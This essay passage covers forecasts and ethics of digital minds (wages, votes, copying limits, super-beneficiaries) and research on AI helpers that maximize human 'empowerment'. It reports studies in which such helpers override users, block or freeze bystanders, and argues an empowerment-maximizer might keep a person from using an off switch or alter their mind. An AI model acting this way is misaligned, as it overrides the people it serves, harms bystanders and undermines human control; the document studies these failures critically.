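| 2045 | 874 million | 62.6 billion | 2.2 billion | 249 billion |

Shiller thinks that demand for digital minds, and people's comfort with them, will probably limit their number more than computing power will. In the median forecast, most digital minds are companions, assistants and game characters, and few have robot bodies. These social roles tie their number loosely to the human population, since a person has time for only so many companions. Simulated people and replacements for office workers have no such limit, and they account for most of the average across all scenarios because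 their numbers are enormous in a few unlikely scenarios.

The count here also depends on the unit. Shiller expects a virtual friend to be active for about six hours a week, so 28 of them could take turns in a single nonstop session. Shiller would count 28 minds, while Li and Bye would count one agent.

Li and Bye, who work with the research group Epoch AI, multiply the number of chips that manufacturers can produce from 2025 through 2027 by the number of sessions each chip can run. They find that these chips could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion using a cheaper one. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, presents nearly two billion as the upper bound. Shiller's moderate scenario has only 44 million digital minds in 2030, in large part because it assumes they get just one ten-thousandth of the computing power. Li and Bye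 estimate how much work AI could do, not how many moral patients there will be, and they warn that there may not be enough demand for so many agents.

Li's November 2026 analysis, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If that pace continued, capacity would double about every five and a half months. Raw computing power grew 2.6-fold over the same period, so each unit of it supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page also reports that the computing power of newly sold AI chips is doubling every nine months.

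All of these figures measure numbers of individuals or amounts of work. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad asked about experience and welfare instead. They surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025: 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. They defined digital minds as having subjective experience, and asked respondents to consider only those with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare.

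The median respondent gave a 90 percent chance that digital minds are possible in principle. The median chance that someone will have created one was 20 percent by 2030, 40 percent by 2040, 50 percent by 2050 and 65 percent by 2100. Caviola and Saad then told respondents to assume that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040. On that assumption, the median respondent expected digital minds' combined capacity for welfare to match that of a billion humans within five years of the first one's creation.

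Capacity for welfare includes the capacity to suffer, and respondents disagreed about whether digital minds' lives would be good on balance, though they leaned slightly toward thinking they would. Most doubted that minds with more than a thousand times a human's capacity would contribute much of the total within ten years. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably has too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. But they cite a larger survey in which the median AI researcher and the median member of the American public likewise gave a 50 percent chance that AI with subjective experience will exist by 2050.

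### Wages, benefits and votes

Shulman and Bostrom (2020) worry in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that rapid copying would break institutions designed for humans. Wages are one example. Suppose a digital accountant costs $1 a day to run, and clients pay each one 100/√N dollars a day when N are working. With 2,500 accountants, the fee is $2, and together they bring in $2,500 a day more than they cost, the largest possible surplus. But anyone who adds another accountant still makes nearly a dollar a day, so competitors keep copying until there are 10,000 accountants, the fee is $1 and the surplus is gone.

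Neither human accountants nor older digital minds that need more hardware for the same work can live on a dollar a day. The economist Thomas Malthus feared that human population growth would have a similar effect, but growth that would take humans centuries might take digital minds a fraction of a human lifetime.

A subsistence income need not mean a bad life. Humans on the edge of subsistence are often hungry and sick, but designers might be able to give a digital mind a blissful life on a dollar's worth of hardware and electricity. On the total view, 10,000 blissful accountants are better than 2,500, even though the 10,000 leave nothing for anyone else.

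Competition could also make lives very short. When a better model comes out, the owner of a server can gain by deleting the old mind and running the new one. A server could run one mind for 80 years or 29,200 minds for a day each. Someone who wants as many agents as possible to have lived should prefer the second option. On the total view, the two options are equally good if every day is equally good. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the short-lived minds might have an especially strong claim to be helped, because dying after a day is a great loss for a being that could have lived for decades.

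That help could be expensive. Suppose a government collects $100,000 a day and gives each of its 1,000 citizens a basic income of $100. If 99,000 digital minds become citizens, everyone gets $1, which keeps a digital mind running but won't feed a human. Humans would fare no better if the government instead spent the money wherever it does the most good. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month can run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life.

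The humans couldn't stop this by voting, because under one person, one vote, the newcomers would have 99 percent of the votes. They would control taxes, benefits and the rules about who owns property, so they wouldn't have to take anything by force. Each newcomer might also have as good a claim to a vote as any human.

### Beings with the strongest claims

These problems arise even if digital minds enjoy life no more than humans do, but super-beneficiaries would get far more out of the same resources. Shulman and Bostrom prefer the term "super-beneficiary" to Nozick's "utility monster", which they consider pejorative and potentially offensive.

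Designers could create digital minds that achieve more well-being than humans do, or achieve it more easily. A mind that ran a thousand times faster than a human brain could experience a thousand years in one calendar year. Designers could remove the boredom and tolerance that weaken human pleasures. They might even make pleasures as intense as the worst pains. There was little evolutionary pressure for such intense pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having more offspring, while no single meal improves that chance nearly as much. If well-being consists of getting what you want, designers could build a mind whose only wish is that someone press a particular red button at least once.

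The forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom's list of paths to super-beneficiaries mixes up two ways of outweighing humans. The first path, cheap reproduction, creates many minds whose combined interests outweigh ours, but it doesn't make any of them better at benefiting from resources. The objection seems right, and the distinction matters for a view that values the number of agents, because a thousand ordinary digital minds count as a thousand agents, while one mind with as much welfare as all of them counts as one.

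Whether many tiny minds or a few giant ones get more welfare from the same hardware depends on how quickly the returns diminish, as with the hundred units of resources. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds turned out to be best.

On a simple utilitarian view, humans who share the world with super-beneficiaries should hand over everything and let humanity die out once it stops being useful. Most people reject that, and many moral theories forbid taking people's property even for a greater good. Nicholas Agar argues that the danger gives humans a reason not to create such beings. But anyone who thinks it very important to create good lives would regard a future without such beings as a catastrophic waste.

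Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise that gives 99.99 percent of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 percent to humans. On the total view, this is about 99.99 percent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They think humans might find it at least 90 percent as good as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world so rich. If total wealth grew a million-fold, for example, humans' 0.01 percent would be a hundred times what they have today.

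The 90 percent figure depends on how quickly people stop benefiting from extra wealth. If welfare rises with the logarithm of wealth relative to today's, a hundredfold increase is worth only a third as much as a million-fold one, and total wealth would have to grow by a factor of 10⁴⁰ for the compromise to reach 90 percent. If welfare instead levels off, as in v = 1 − 1/r, where r is wealth as a multiple of today's, humans get 99 percent of the possible benefit from the hundredfold increase. In both cases, most people would presumably be glad to be a hundred times richer.

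It is less clear why the digital minds would keep this bargain once they vastly outnumbered humans. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold it. They compare the result to the protection societies already give minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British Royal Family.

Many people would object if parents edited their child's genes to make her loyal to a political system. Shulman and Bostrom reply that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, so there may be no natural default to respect. They add that programmers might be able to instill this loyalty without the inner conflict a child might suffer. The first reply doesn't apply to a simulation of a particular human brain, which already has that person's preferences.

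### Limits on copying

Shulman and Bostrom judge rules for digital minds partly by asking whether people would accept the same rules for humans in a similar position. If humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, most societies would probably limit births, because a few reckless parents could bankrupt any welfare system. The law might require parents to post a bond large enough to meet each child's needs, or ration births with permits. If people could duplicate themselves, they might have to share their voting power with the duplicates.

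Such rules might be acceptable for digital minds too. Shulman and Bostrom discuss the principle that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. The rules fit this principle because they limit any being that can reproduce in minutes, whether or not it is digital.

Sharing votes works best right after the copying. If Ana makes 99 copies of herself to outvote Ben about the sluice gate, the hundred Anas share one vote and Ben still has his own. Twenty years later, though, the Anas may have different jobs and want different water levels, and it is hard to justify giving each a hundredth of Ben's vote when a human child eventually gets a full one. But if copies also gained full votes after a time, Ana's plan would still succeed after a delay. The rule also doesn't cover minds created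 by a company, which has no vote to share.

Someone who wants as many agents as possible can accept shared votes, which don't directly prevent anyone from existing. A limit on births is harder for them to accept, but it could still lead to more agents over time. Suppose each digital accountant lasts ten years. If there are 10,000 of them and they destroy civilization after a decade in a war over benefits, only 10,000 will ever have lived. If a quota instead holds the population at 2,500 and prevents war for a century, 25,000 will have lived.

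On the total view, a bond is usually better than a quota, because it stops only those copies whose creators can't provide for them. But a bond high enough to guarantee every copy a comfortable life also prevents some lives that would be modest but still good. The total view counts each of those as a loss, unless it would have reduced others' welfare by more than it added.

Limits on votes are less appealing to someone who wants agents to be more powerful as well as more numerous. When Ana copies herself, one agent becomes a hundred, but each has only a hundredth of the say over the water level that she had before.

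## AI that maximizes one person's options

Anyone who wants agents to be more powerful needs a way to measure power, and most power can't be measured by counting votes. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed a measure that researchers have since used to build AI helpers. These helpers try to leave you able to do as many different things as possible, instead of trying to work out what you want.

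Klyubin and his coauthors were interested in evolution. A bacterium does better with more sugar around it, a chimpanzee with higher status, and a person with more money, and they argued that each benefits by having more options. They hypothesized that a single "local and universal utility function" might help creatures of any species survive.

### Measuring options in bits

The measure treats the world as a communication channel, like a telephone line. An agent sends a signal by acting and receives it by sensing what happens next. The more of the signal gets through, the more control the agent has.

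Mutual information, written I(A; S), is the average number of bits that the outcome S reveals about the action A. It equals H(S) − H(S|A), which is the uncertainty about the outcome before you know the action, minus the uncertainty that remains once you know it. Both depend on how often the agent chooses each action. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any pattern of choices can achieve:

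E = max I(A; S), over all ways of choosing A

Channel-capacity empowerment is this number when A is a sequence of n actions and S is what the agent senses after the last one.

Suppose Ana can bring about k different outcomes, and each of her actions leads to one outcome with certainty. If you know her action, you know the outcome, so H(S|A) is zero. H(S) is largest when she makes all k outcomes equally likely, and it then equals log₂ k bits. Two outcomes therefore give her 1 bit, four give her 2, and each further doubling of the number of outcomes adds 1 bit.

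Unreliable actions count for less. If a lever always moves the sluice gate up or down as Ana intends, she has 1 bit. If the gate goes the wrong way one time in ten, she has 0.53 bits, and if it goes the wrong way half the time, she has 0 bits. A hundred buttons that all do the same thing also give her 0 bits.

Ana's score is the same whether or not she ever touches the lever. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in *Empowerment – an Introduction* that the measure concerns how an agent could affect the world, not what it does. According to *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), the pattern of choices that achieves the maximum is used only to score her situation and doesn't predict her behavior.

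### Opening a door

Ana stands in the middle of a three-by-three-cell room. A door in the middle of one wall leads to an identical room. At each step she can stay or move to one of the four adjacent cells, and she always knows where she is. She can't open the door herself, but a helper can.

| Steps ahead | Cells in reach, door closed | Bits | Cells in reach, door open | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
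| 1 | 5 | 2.32 | 5 | 2.32 |
| 2 | 9 | 3.17 | 10 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 9 | 3.17 | 13 | 3.70 |
| 5 | 9 | 3.17 | 18 | 4.17 |

Opening the door doubles the number of cells Ana can reach in five steps, which gives her one more bit. She can't get to the door in one step, so a helper that looks only one step ahead has no reason to open it.

Klyubin and colleagues work through similar cases in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a companion paper from the same year. On an endless grid, an agent can reach 61 cells in five steps, which gives it 5.93 bits of empowerment. An immovable box nearby lowers the figure slightly, to 5.86 at worst. A box that the agent can push raises it to as much as 7.79, because the agent can also choose where the box ends up. If the agent can't perceive the box, pushing it adds nothing. Death brings empowerment to zero, since every action then has the same effect.

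The number of bits doesn't depend on what the cells contain. Suppose a second door in Ana's room leads to a closet of one cell, where she keeps her insulin. Opening the closet adds only 0.15 bits, so a helper that could open just one door would let her into the empty room. A helper that looked several weeks ahead would avoid this mistake, because without insulin Ana would die and lose all her options. But if the closet held her late mother's letters, the helper might still choose the empty room, however far ahead it looked.

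### Cannell's argument

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), Jacob Cannell argues that a safe AI only has to empower us and doesn't need a detailed model of human values. He relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will seek many of the same means, such as money, knowledge and staying alive. These will probably help you get whatever you turn out to want in a thousand years.

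Cannell says that at least one of these claims must be true:

1. In realistic environments, agents with different goals don't converge on seeking power.
2. An approximate drive for power is not useful for AGI.
3. AGI will not learn models of itself and others.
4. The difference between a selfish AGI and an altruistic one comes down to whose power it maximizes.

He considers the first three implausible. The first contradicts intuition and existing theory, and anyone who rejects it has little reason to accept the second. The third is unlikely because a capable AI needs a model of the world that includes itself and other people. That leaves the fourth. To turn a selfish AI into an altruistic one, engineers would have it rank its plans by someone else's future power instead of its own. The AI would then follow a version of the golden rule by doing for Ana what a selfish and far-sighted Ana would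 want.

One commenter replied that all four claims could be false, and that Cannell gives no compelling argument that one of them must be true. This seems right. Even if power is useful for nearly every goal and AGI will model people very well, an altruistic AI also has to care about promises, privacy and what people enjoy. So changing whose power it maximizes would not be enough to make it altruistic.

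Another commenter doubted that an AI would learn a clear enough concept of empowerment from everyday examples, because they could not think how to spend a trillion dollars on empowering a pet turtle. They suggested that people write down an exact formula and teach it to the AI with many worked examples.

Cannell grants that the fourth claim doesn't make alignment automatic. The claim also implies that an altruistic AI would begin by gathering power for itself, just as a selfish one would. He expects it to be very hard to tell the two apart by what they say or do, and suggests testing AIs in simulated worlds and developing tools to inspect how they think.

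### Power as a means and as an end

Instrumental convergence is a claim about what is useful as a means. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, cite a theorem by Turner and colleagues that supports it. Roughly, if the futures one action makes possible include a copy of every future another action makes possible, plus others, then the first action is better for most goals. The theorem allows exceptions, and it doesn't imply that having more futures to choose from is good in itself.

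Only someone who values power for its own sake would think the world is better because Ana has a key to a room she will never want to enter. Cannell would make human power the AI's final goal because power helps people get whatever else they value. He doesn't argue that power is valuable for its own sake.

People who say they value power for its own sake often value it for something else, such as enjoyment. One of Cannell's commenters called empowerment "an end in itself" but explained that being empowered is fun and a relief, which are forms of welfare. The same commenter thought power much sweeter when you win it than when someone gives it to you, so an AI that handed it out might make it less enjoyable. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) cites studies in which people associated low empowerment with frustration and performed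 better when they had more power. Those are good reasons to want power, but they don't apply to power that brings neither enjoyment nor success.

Cannell thinks an AI that served a few particular people might try to end reproduction because reproduction uses a lot of resources. An AI that served humanity broadly might still aim to have people move their minds onto computers and to reduce the biological population. Neither AI would value having more people. Someone who reads Genesis as a command to multiply would have to oppose both.

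### Moving blocks and landing spacecraft

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, tested a helper that increases a person's options against one that guesses the person's goal. In their first experiment, blocks too heavy for a simulated person to move surround the person on a grid. The helper can see the person and the blocks and can move the blocks, but it doesn't know which cell the person wants to reach. The researchers ran 100 trials with different goals and counted a trial as a failure if the person hadn't arrived after 1,000 steps. These are the results when the person starts in the center of the grid:

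| Helper | Success | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses between two goals, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Guesses between two goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Treats every cell as a possible goal | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximizes the person's options | 100% | 4.80 |
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |

The helpers that guessed the person's goal sometimes put a block on the cell the person wanted. The person then waited next to it, which told the helper nothing new, and neither did anything useful again. The helper that maximized options avoided this problem but took almost twice as long as a helper with a good short list of goals. Du and colleagues conclude that guessing is better when the list is short and correct, and suggest combining the two methods.

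In their second experiment, twenty human participants played Lunar Lander, a video game in which you fire thrusters to set a spacecraft down between two flags. An AI copilot could override their controls but couldn't see the flags. Computing the player's exact empowerment would have taken too long, so the researchers used a rough substitute. They simulated ten random flights from each position and measured how widely the endpoints varied. One version of the copilot earned rewards only for playing well, and the other also earned a small bonus for keeping this variation high.

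Players landed successfully 33 percent of the time with the second copilot and 17 percent with the first. They rated the second 6.4 out of 7 for making the game easier and the first 5.55. They rated their control at 4.7 with the second and 3.6 with the first, but that difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for asking several questions. Some players said that the craft was steadier but that they had less control over its sideways thrusters.

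When the researchers set the bonus too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a lander has more options in the air than on the ground. The experiment supports adding some concern for options to an ordinary goal, but counts against maximizing options alone.

### The helper in the hallway

Du and colleagues' method needs a simulator to predict what the person could do. Franzmeyer and colleagues wanted a helper that could learn by watching. Their simplest measure counts the states that another agent, the leader, might reach within n steps, given how the leader usually behaves. In one example, the leader wants an apple, and the helper gets no reward when the leader eats it.

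In one test, a door separates the leader from the apple and stays open only while the helper stands on a switch. Helpers that looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the future learned to stand there. Those that looked only a short way ahead and gave the future little weight did nothing useful, for the same reason a one-step helper wouldn't open Ana's door.

In another test, the door was always open and the apple lay at the end of a narrow hallway, so the leader needed no help. But a helper with a short planning horizon and a strong concern for the future blocked the entrance. Someone in a dead end has few places to go next, so the helper protected the leader's options by keeping the leader away from the apple.

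Franzmeyer and colleagues could prevent this by making the helper look further ahead. But when they ran Du and colleagues' method in the same two tests, a longer horizon made it worse. Of the horizons they tried, from one to twelve steps, the helper opened the door only at two to five and left the hallway clear only at one or two, so only a two-step horizon passed both tests. A designer therefore can't assume that looking further ahead is always safer. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the longer horizon hurt because the method's substitute for empowerment partly measures the helper's own options.

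For larger environments, the researchers used a simpler measure, the uncertainty about the leader's next move. In a foraging game, two agents must stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. A helper that maximized this uncertainty was about as useful as one that received the leader's own rewards, and much better than one that moved at random. In a game of tag, three such helpers protected a leader from pursuers better than helpers trained directly on the leader's rewards. The researchers suggest that the leader's choice gives a helper constant feedback, while a helper trained on rewards learns mainly when the leader gets caught.

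They also tried a game without movement through space. At each turn, a helper distributes three kinds of resource between two consumers, each of whom dislikes a different kind. When the helper distributed resources at random, consumers failed to get what they had chosen 33.6 percent of the time. The failure rate was 8.1 percent for a helper trained on the consumers' preferences, and between 7.1 and 8.2 percent for helpers that maximized choice.

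These are good results for helpers that weren't told what the others wanted. But uncertainty about someone's next move is an odd measure of their power, because an indecisive leader scores higher than one who knows exactly where to go. If such a helper could influence the leader's mind as well as the surroundings, it could raise its score by making the leader indecisive.

### Coding assistants that stop early

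*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to assistants that suggest code while a programmer types. These assistants often write a long block of code based on a wrong assumption, which the programmer accepts and then has to repair.

Ellis and colleagues reasoned that predictable typing gives a programmer little power, because anyone could have guessed the result. They therefore trained their assistant, Empower, to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a decision to make. To find that point, they used a language model to estimate the probability of each next piece of text in an existing program, and multiplied the probabilities together. If the next three pieces have probabilities of 98, 97 and 95 percent, their product is 90 percent. If the fourth is a function name with a probability of 30 percent, the product falls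 to 27 percent, so with a threshold of 80 percent, the training example would end just before the name.

The researchers first tested the assistants on 554 programming problems, with a second language model playing the programmer. With one small model as the assistant, Empower raised the share of problems solved to 17.6 percent, compared with 7.0 percent for the best alternative. With a different model playing the programmer, the figures were 28.2 and 17.0 percent. With another assistant model, the gap was smaller, with Empower at 21.8 percent and the best alternative at 19.8 percent, a difference about the size of the margin of error on each score.

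Eighteen people then tried Empower and an untrained assistant that could suggest at most 20 pieces of text at a time. They didn't know which was which.

| | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found it more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
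| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

All the differences the researchers tested were statistically significant except the one in relevance. In the ICML 2026 version, they suggest that people like an assistant that does the easy parts and leaves the interesting work to them.

That may be true, but Empower also made fewer suggestions, which were about half as long, and people may simply dislike interruptions. The study doesn't report whether the human programmers solved more problems. The training method comes from the mathematics of empowerment, but it doesn't calculate how many different programs a person could write. It uses the predictability of the next stretch of text instead, which the researchers call a rough approximation. The study is better evidence for leaving decisions to people than for maximizing their options.

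### Saving and spending

All these experiments lasted minutes or a few dozen moves, but Cannell's argument concerns the very long run. Over that time, never spending money is the financial equivalent of the lander's hovering. If Ana invests $100 at 5 percent a year, she will have about $1,147 in fifty years. An AI that maximizes her options would therefore favor investing the money over spending it on dinner. The same reasoning would still apply in fifty years and at any time after that.

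The commenter Charlie Steiner made this argument against Cannell. An AI that only wants you to be powerful would oppose your using that power, because you might use it up. Its best outcome would be for you to want nothing but power. Steiner compares this to rivers that all run into one ocean, because you would end up the same whether you started out kind or sadistic.

Cannell replies that what is best for your power is also best for your long-term goals, whatever they are. He expresses this with a discount factor β, the fraction of its value that a benefit keeps for each year you wait. If β is 0.95, a benefit fifty years away counts about 8 percent as much as the same benefit today, and if β is 0.999, it counts about 95 percent as much. He argues that as β approaches 1, the best plan for gaining power becomes the same as the best plan for achieving almost any goal.

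This is plausible for the early part of a plan. Two people might both save for thirty years, after which one builds a hospital and the other a casino. But power is useful to them only because they eventually use it, and an AI that never lets them do so defeats the purpose of saving. Someone who values power as an end could accept endless saving, but in Cannell's argument power is a means.

Cannell accepts part of the objection, which is why his title includes "almost". He would have the AI learn people's short-term wishes directly and use empowerment for the long term, since he thinks short-term wishes are much easier to learn. He also says that much apparent spending converts one kind of power into another. Dinner with friends costs money but strengthens friendships, and an expensive submarine trip gives you a good story. This is true of many dinners, but he admits that it doesn't explain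 why someone might enjoy eating alone.

The combined approach needs a date at which the long term begins. One commenter points out that setting it too near would make the AI short-sighted, while setting it too far away would mean Ana never gets her dinner. Cannell suggests moving the AI's discount factor closer to that of humans, but warns that if it moves too far, power and other goals would no longer agree.

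### Choices that close off other choices

People often want to give up options. One commenter gave the examples of environmentalists who volunteer to be tied to a tree and tourists who seal themselves in a submarine. The commenter argued that people need to be able to commit to a decision and its consequences, and cited the hovering copilot as evidence that an AI might stop them.

Cannell blames the copilot's behavior on a bad setting and a short game. If the craft had limited fuel and the pilot had years of work to do on the ground, landing would preserve the most options. Those changes would fix the copilot's behavior in Lunar Lander, but the tourist may never recover the options that the submarine trip used up.

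The commenter JenniferRM gave the hardest case, in which someone spends 500 years climbing mountains, proving theorems and skiing on the moons of Saturn, then decides that this universe is not for them and wants to die. An AI that maximizes this person's options would have to object. Cannell agreed, but said that a person the AI had already made very powerful might not need its approval. JenniferRM replied that the design has failed if you have to overpower or negotiate with the AI to get something you validly want.

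In another reply, Cannell argues that an ideal AI should prevent suicide. He imagines Bob, who is happy until a cosmic ray causes a brain tumor that makes him suicidal. The earlier Bob would have wanted someone to intervene, and the later Bob would probably accept a cure. The argument is convincing in Bob's case, because an illness changed his mind and treatment could change it back, but it applies much less to someone who has considered for centuries whether to die and has no illness to cure. Another commenter noted that several countries permit euthanasia.

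Cannell also expects an empowering AI to give people power over itself. But a working off switch gives Ana one more option, and she may lose most of the others if she uses it. An AI that maximizes her options over time would therefore have reason to give her the switch and make sure she never presses it.

### Control without understanding

More bits don't always mean more control in the ordinary sense. One commenter imagined an AI that puts a person in front of a box that encrypts everything they do and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Suppose the box has 40 keys, Ana presses ten of them, and every sequence produces a different universe. She has 53 bits of empowerment. A sluice gate with eleven settings would give her only 3.5 bits, but she could set it to the level she wants, whereas she has no idea which universe her keys will produce.

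Cannell had already described a similar problem. You could type a string of characters right now that would give you billions of dollars in someone else's cryptocurrency. Channel capacity counts that money as yours, even though you could never work out what to type. He suggests counting only outcomes that a person could realistically figure out how to reach, which would also solve most of the problem with the box. In their work on empowering many people, Heitzig and Potham instead count the goals a person can reliably reach.

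Measuring power through an agent's senses creates another loophole. In a world made of text, a command that repeats whatever you type would give you nearly the maximum number of bits, and a mirror might do the same in a visual world. Cannell recommends measuring an agent's effect on the state of the world instead. That would remove the mirror's advantage but not the box's, since Ana's key presses do change the universe.

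### Whose options they are

To increase Ana's options over a thousand years, an AI has to know which future person is Ana. The formula doesn't identify her, since it covers only actions and their results. If Ben took her place in the grid example, the room with the open door would give him the same 4.17 bits.

This matters because an AI could increase Ana's power by changing her. One commenter imagined an AI that could spend Monday either gathering resources to give her on Tuesday or brainwashing her to be more power-hungry, so that she gathers more for herself from Tuesday on. The commenter couldn't see how the formula would favor the first option.

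Cannell answers that the AI must track Ana as the same person over time to calculate her power, so the method requires preserving her identity. He also thinks it would be easier for a superhuman AI to make her rich than to turn her into someone who could make herself rich. If the AI did eventually alter her mind, he expects the changes to be in her long-term interest.

Steiner responds that an AI would treat identity as a limit to work around, looking for the most powerful being that still passes whatever test for being Ana its designers had chosen. If the test were her memories, it could keep those and discard her love of anything that costs money. Cannell concedes that optimizing only for power "may eventually change us or strip away some of our human values", but not most of them, and adds that competition among digital minds would push people in the same direction anyway. Such competition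 would make the change more likely without making it desirable. Cannell's argument also leaves open what the AI should do if Ana becomes a hundred copies, each with a claim to be her.

An AI that maximizes only one person's options doesn't account for conflicts between people. A helper working for Ana would give her full control of the sluice gate, even if Ben lost his say and his fields flooded. Such effects on bystanders are a reason to count everyone's options. However, *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that the formula for one agent doesn't extend directly to several who affect one another.

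## AI that empowers many people at once

Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, tested how often a helper that maximizes one person's options takes power away from someone else nearby. They call this disempowerment, which can happen even if nobody intends it.

### Helping one person at another's expense

Homes and hospitals, where assistive robots might be most useful, usually contain several people. A robot that works for a nurse shares the corridors with patients and other staff. Yang and colleagues quote Henry Evans, a quadriplegic man who uses and researches assistive robots. Evans warns that people won't use a device regularly unless it also makes the caregiver's life much easier.

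Disempower-Grid is a set of small simulated worlds made of square cells. Each world contains walls, boxes, an assistant, the user it serves, and a bystander. The user and the bystander each earn a reward for reaching a goal, and in some worlds they have to touch a key first. Both can stand on the same goal at once, so neither has to lose for the other to win, but they can't walk through boxes or each other. The assistant doesn't know what either person wants. It learns by trial and error to raise the user's channel-capacity empowerment.

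In one world, the user starts out trapped in a corner, and the assistant can push and pull the boxes next to it. The assistant learned to block a hallway with a box, which gave the user more room but shut the bystander in. Stepping aside would have helped the user just as much. The assistant could also have pulled the box back afterwards, but it didn't because its objective didn't include the bystander's options.

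Making the assistant weaker didn't solve the problem. When it could only push boxes, it helped the user less and harmed the bystander about as much. A third assistant had no body and moved boxes from outside the grid, so it couldn't stand in anyone's way, but the bystander still lost power. In the fourth world, the assistant could also freeze the bystander for four steps. Nobody had told it to hinder anyone, yet it froze the bystander more often as training went on. The researchers repeated all four tests with three other measures of the user's options, including the spread of endpoints from the Lunar Lander experiment, and the bystander lost power every time.

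To see how often this happens, Yang and colleagues kept the walls and boxes of the first world fixed and moved the keys and goals. The bystander lost power in 106 of 110 versions, including some in which the two people had different goals. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, so the assistant couldn't block it with the box. For a later version of the paper, they generated 400 layouts. The bystander lost power in 27 to 96 percent of them, depending on what the assistant maximized and what it could do.

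These figures are a poor guide to how often a household robot would cause such trouble. The program that generates the layouts puts boxes around the user and keeps them off the bystander's path, so the user starts with a lot to gain and the bystander with a lot to lose. Yang and colleagues also note that the problem arises only where there is a bottleneck, such as a hallway that only one person can pass through at a time. Bottlenecks are common in real life, though, and include doorways and shared cars.

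The later version also proves a condition under which disempowerment must occur. Suppose that the assistant closes a bottleneck four more times than another assistant would, and that each closure reduces the bystander's power by at least half a bit. The bystander then loses at least two bits. If everything else the assistant does differently gives back at most one bit, the bystander ends up with less power than under the other assistant. The proof only adds up gains and losses, but it shows that an assistant that is neither hostile nor wrong about the user can still disempower a bystander if it has enough chances to gain something for the user by reducing the bystander's power.

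The obvious remedy is joint empowerment, in which the assistant maximizes the sum of both people's empowerment. This worked well for the bystander, although Yang and colleagues had expected it to fall short. In the 106 versions where the original assistant did harm, the joint assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent and had no significant effect in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward as a result. In one layout that the researchers examined more closely, both people still did better than with an assistant that acted at random.

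Whether it is fair to give the user less help for the sake of bystanders depends on whom the assistant is meant to serve. Someone who buys a robot may resent it spending the afternoon on a neighbor's errands, but a neighbor whom the robot leaves shut in a hallway has a stronger complaint. Joint empowerment also gets harder with more bystanders, because the assistant has to know what each of them is able to do.

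Conflicts like this also arise without walls and boxes. *Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of the right to be forgotten, which empowers people who want information about themselves erased, at the expense of those who would publish it or search for it. The paper leaves open how to empower people whose interests conflict. Adding up their bits is not a full answer, because the total still rises when Ana gains more than Ben loses, for example if taking three bits from Ben gives Ana six.

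### Counting the goals a person can reach

Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham, an independent researcher, designed an objective that limits such trades. They proposed it in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and derived a revised form from axioms in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026).

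Their AI doesn't try to guess what a person wants. It works from a list of goals the person might have and a model of how people behave when they pursue each one. For each goal, it estimates C, the probability that the person would reach the goal if they tried, reduced a little for every step of delay. If each step keeps 99 percent of the value, a goal that the person is certain to reach in ten steps has a C of 0.90. Goal-attainment power is then

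I = log₂ Σ C^ζ, summed over the goals on the list

If Ana can choose among k goals and reach any of them immediately with certainty, she has log₂ k bits of power, just as with channel capacity. The exponent ζ makes unreliable options count for less, and Heitzig and Potham suggest setting it to 2. If Ana can choose between two certain outcomes, she has 1 bit. If she can instead choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, each outcome has a C of ½. Since 4 × (½)² = 1 and log₂ 1 = 0, she has no power.

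This solves the problem of the encrypting box, whose keys gave Ana 53 bits of channel-capacity empowerment over the fate of the universe. The box adds almost nothing to her goal-attainment power, because she has practically no chance of getting whichever universe she wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* describes a similar case, in which someone rewires an interface so that the user's actions still affect the outcome, but every goal leads to the wrong one.

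The same paper proves that high goal-attainment power guarantees some channel-capacity empowerment, but the reverse doesn't hold. In simulations of random one-step environments, the measures the paper compares were correlated, but they ranked the same situation best only about half the time. A designer who switches measures may therefore end up with an AI that behaves quite differently.

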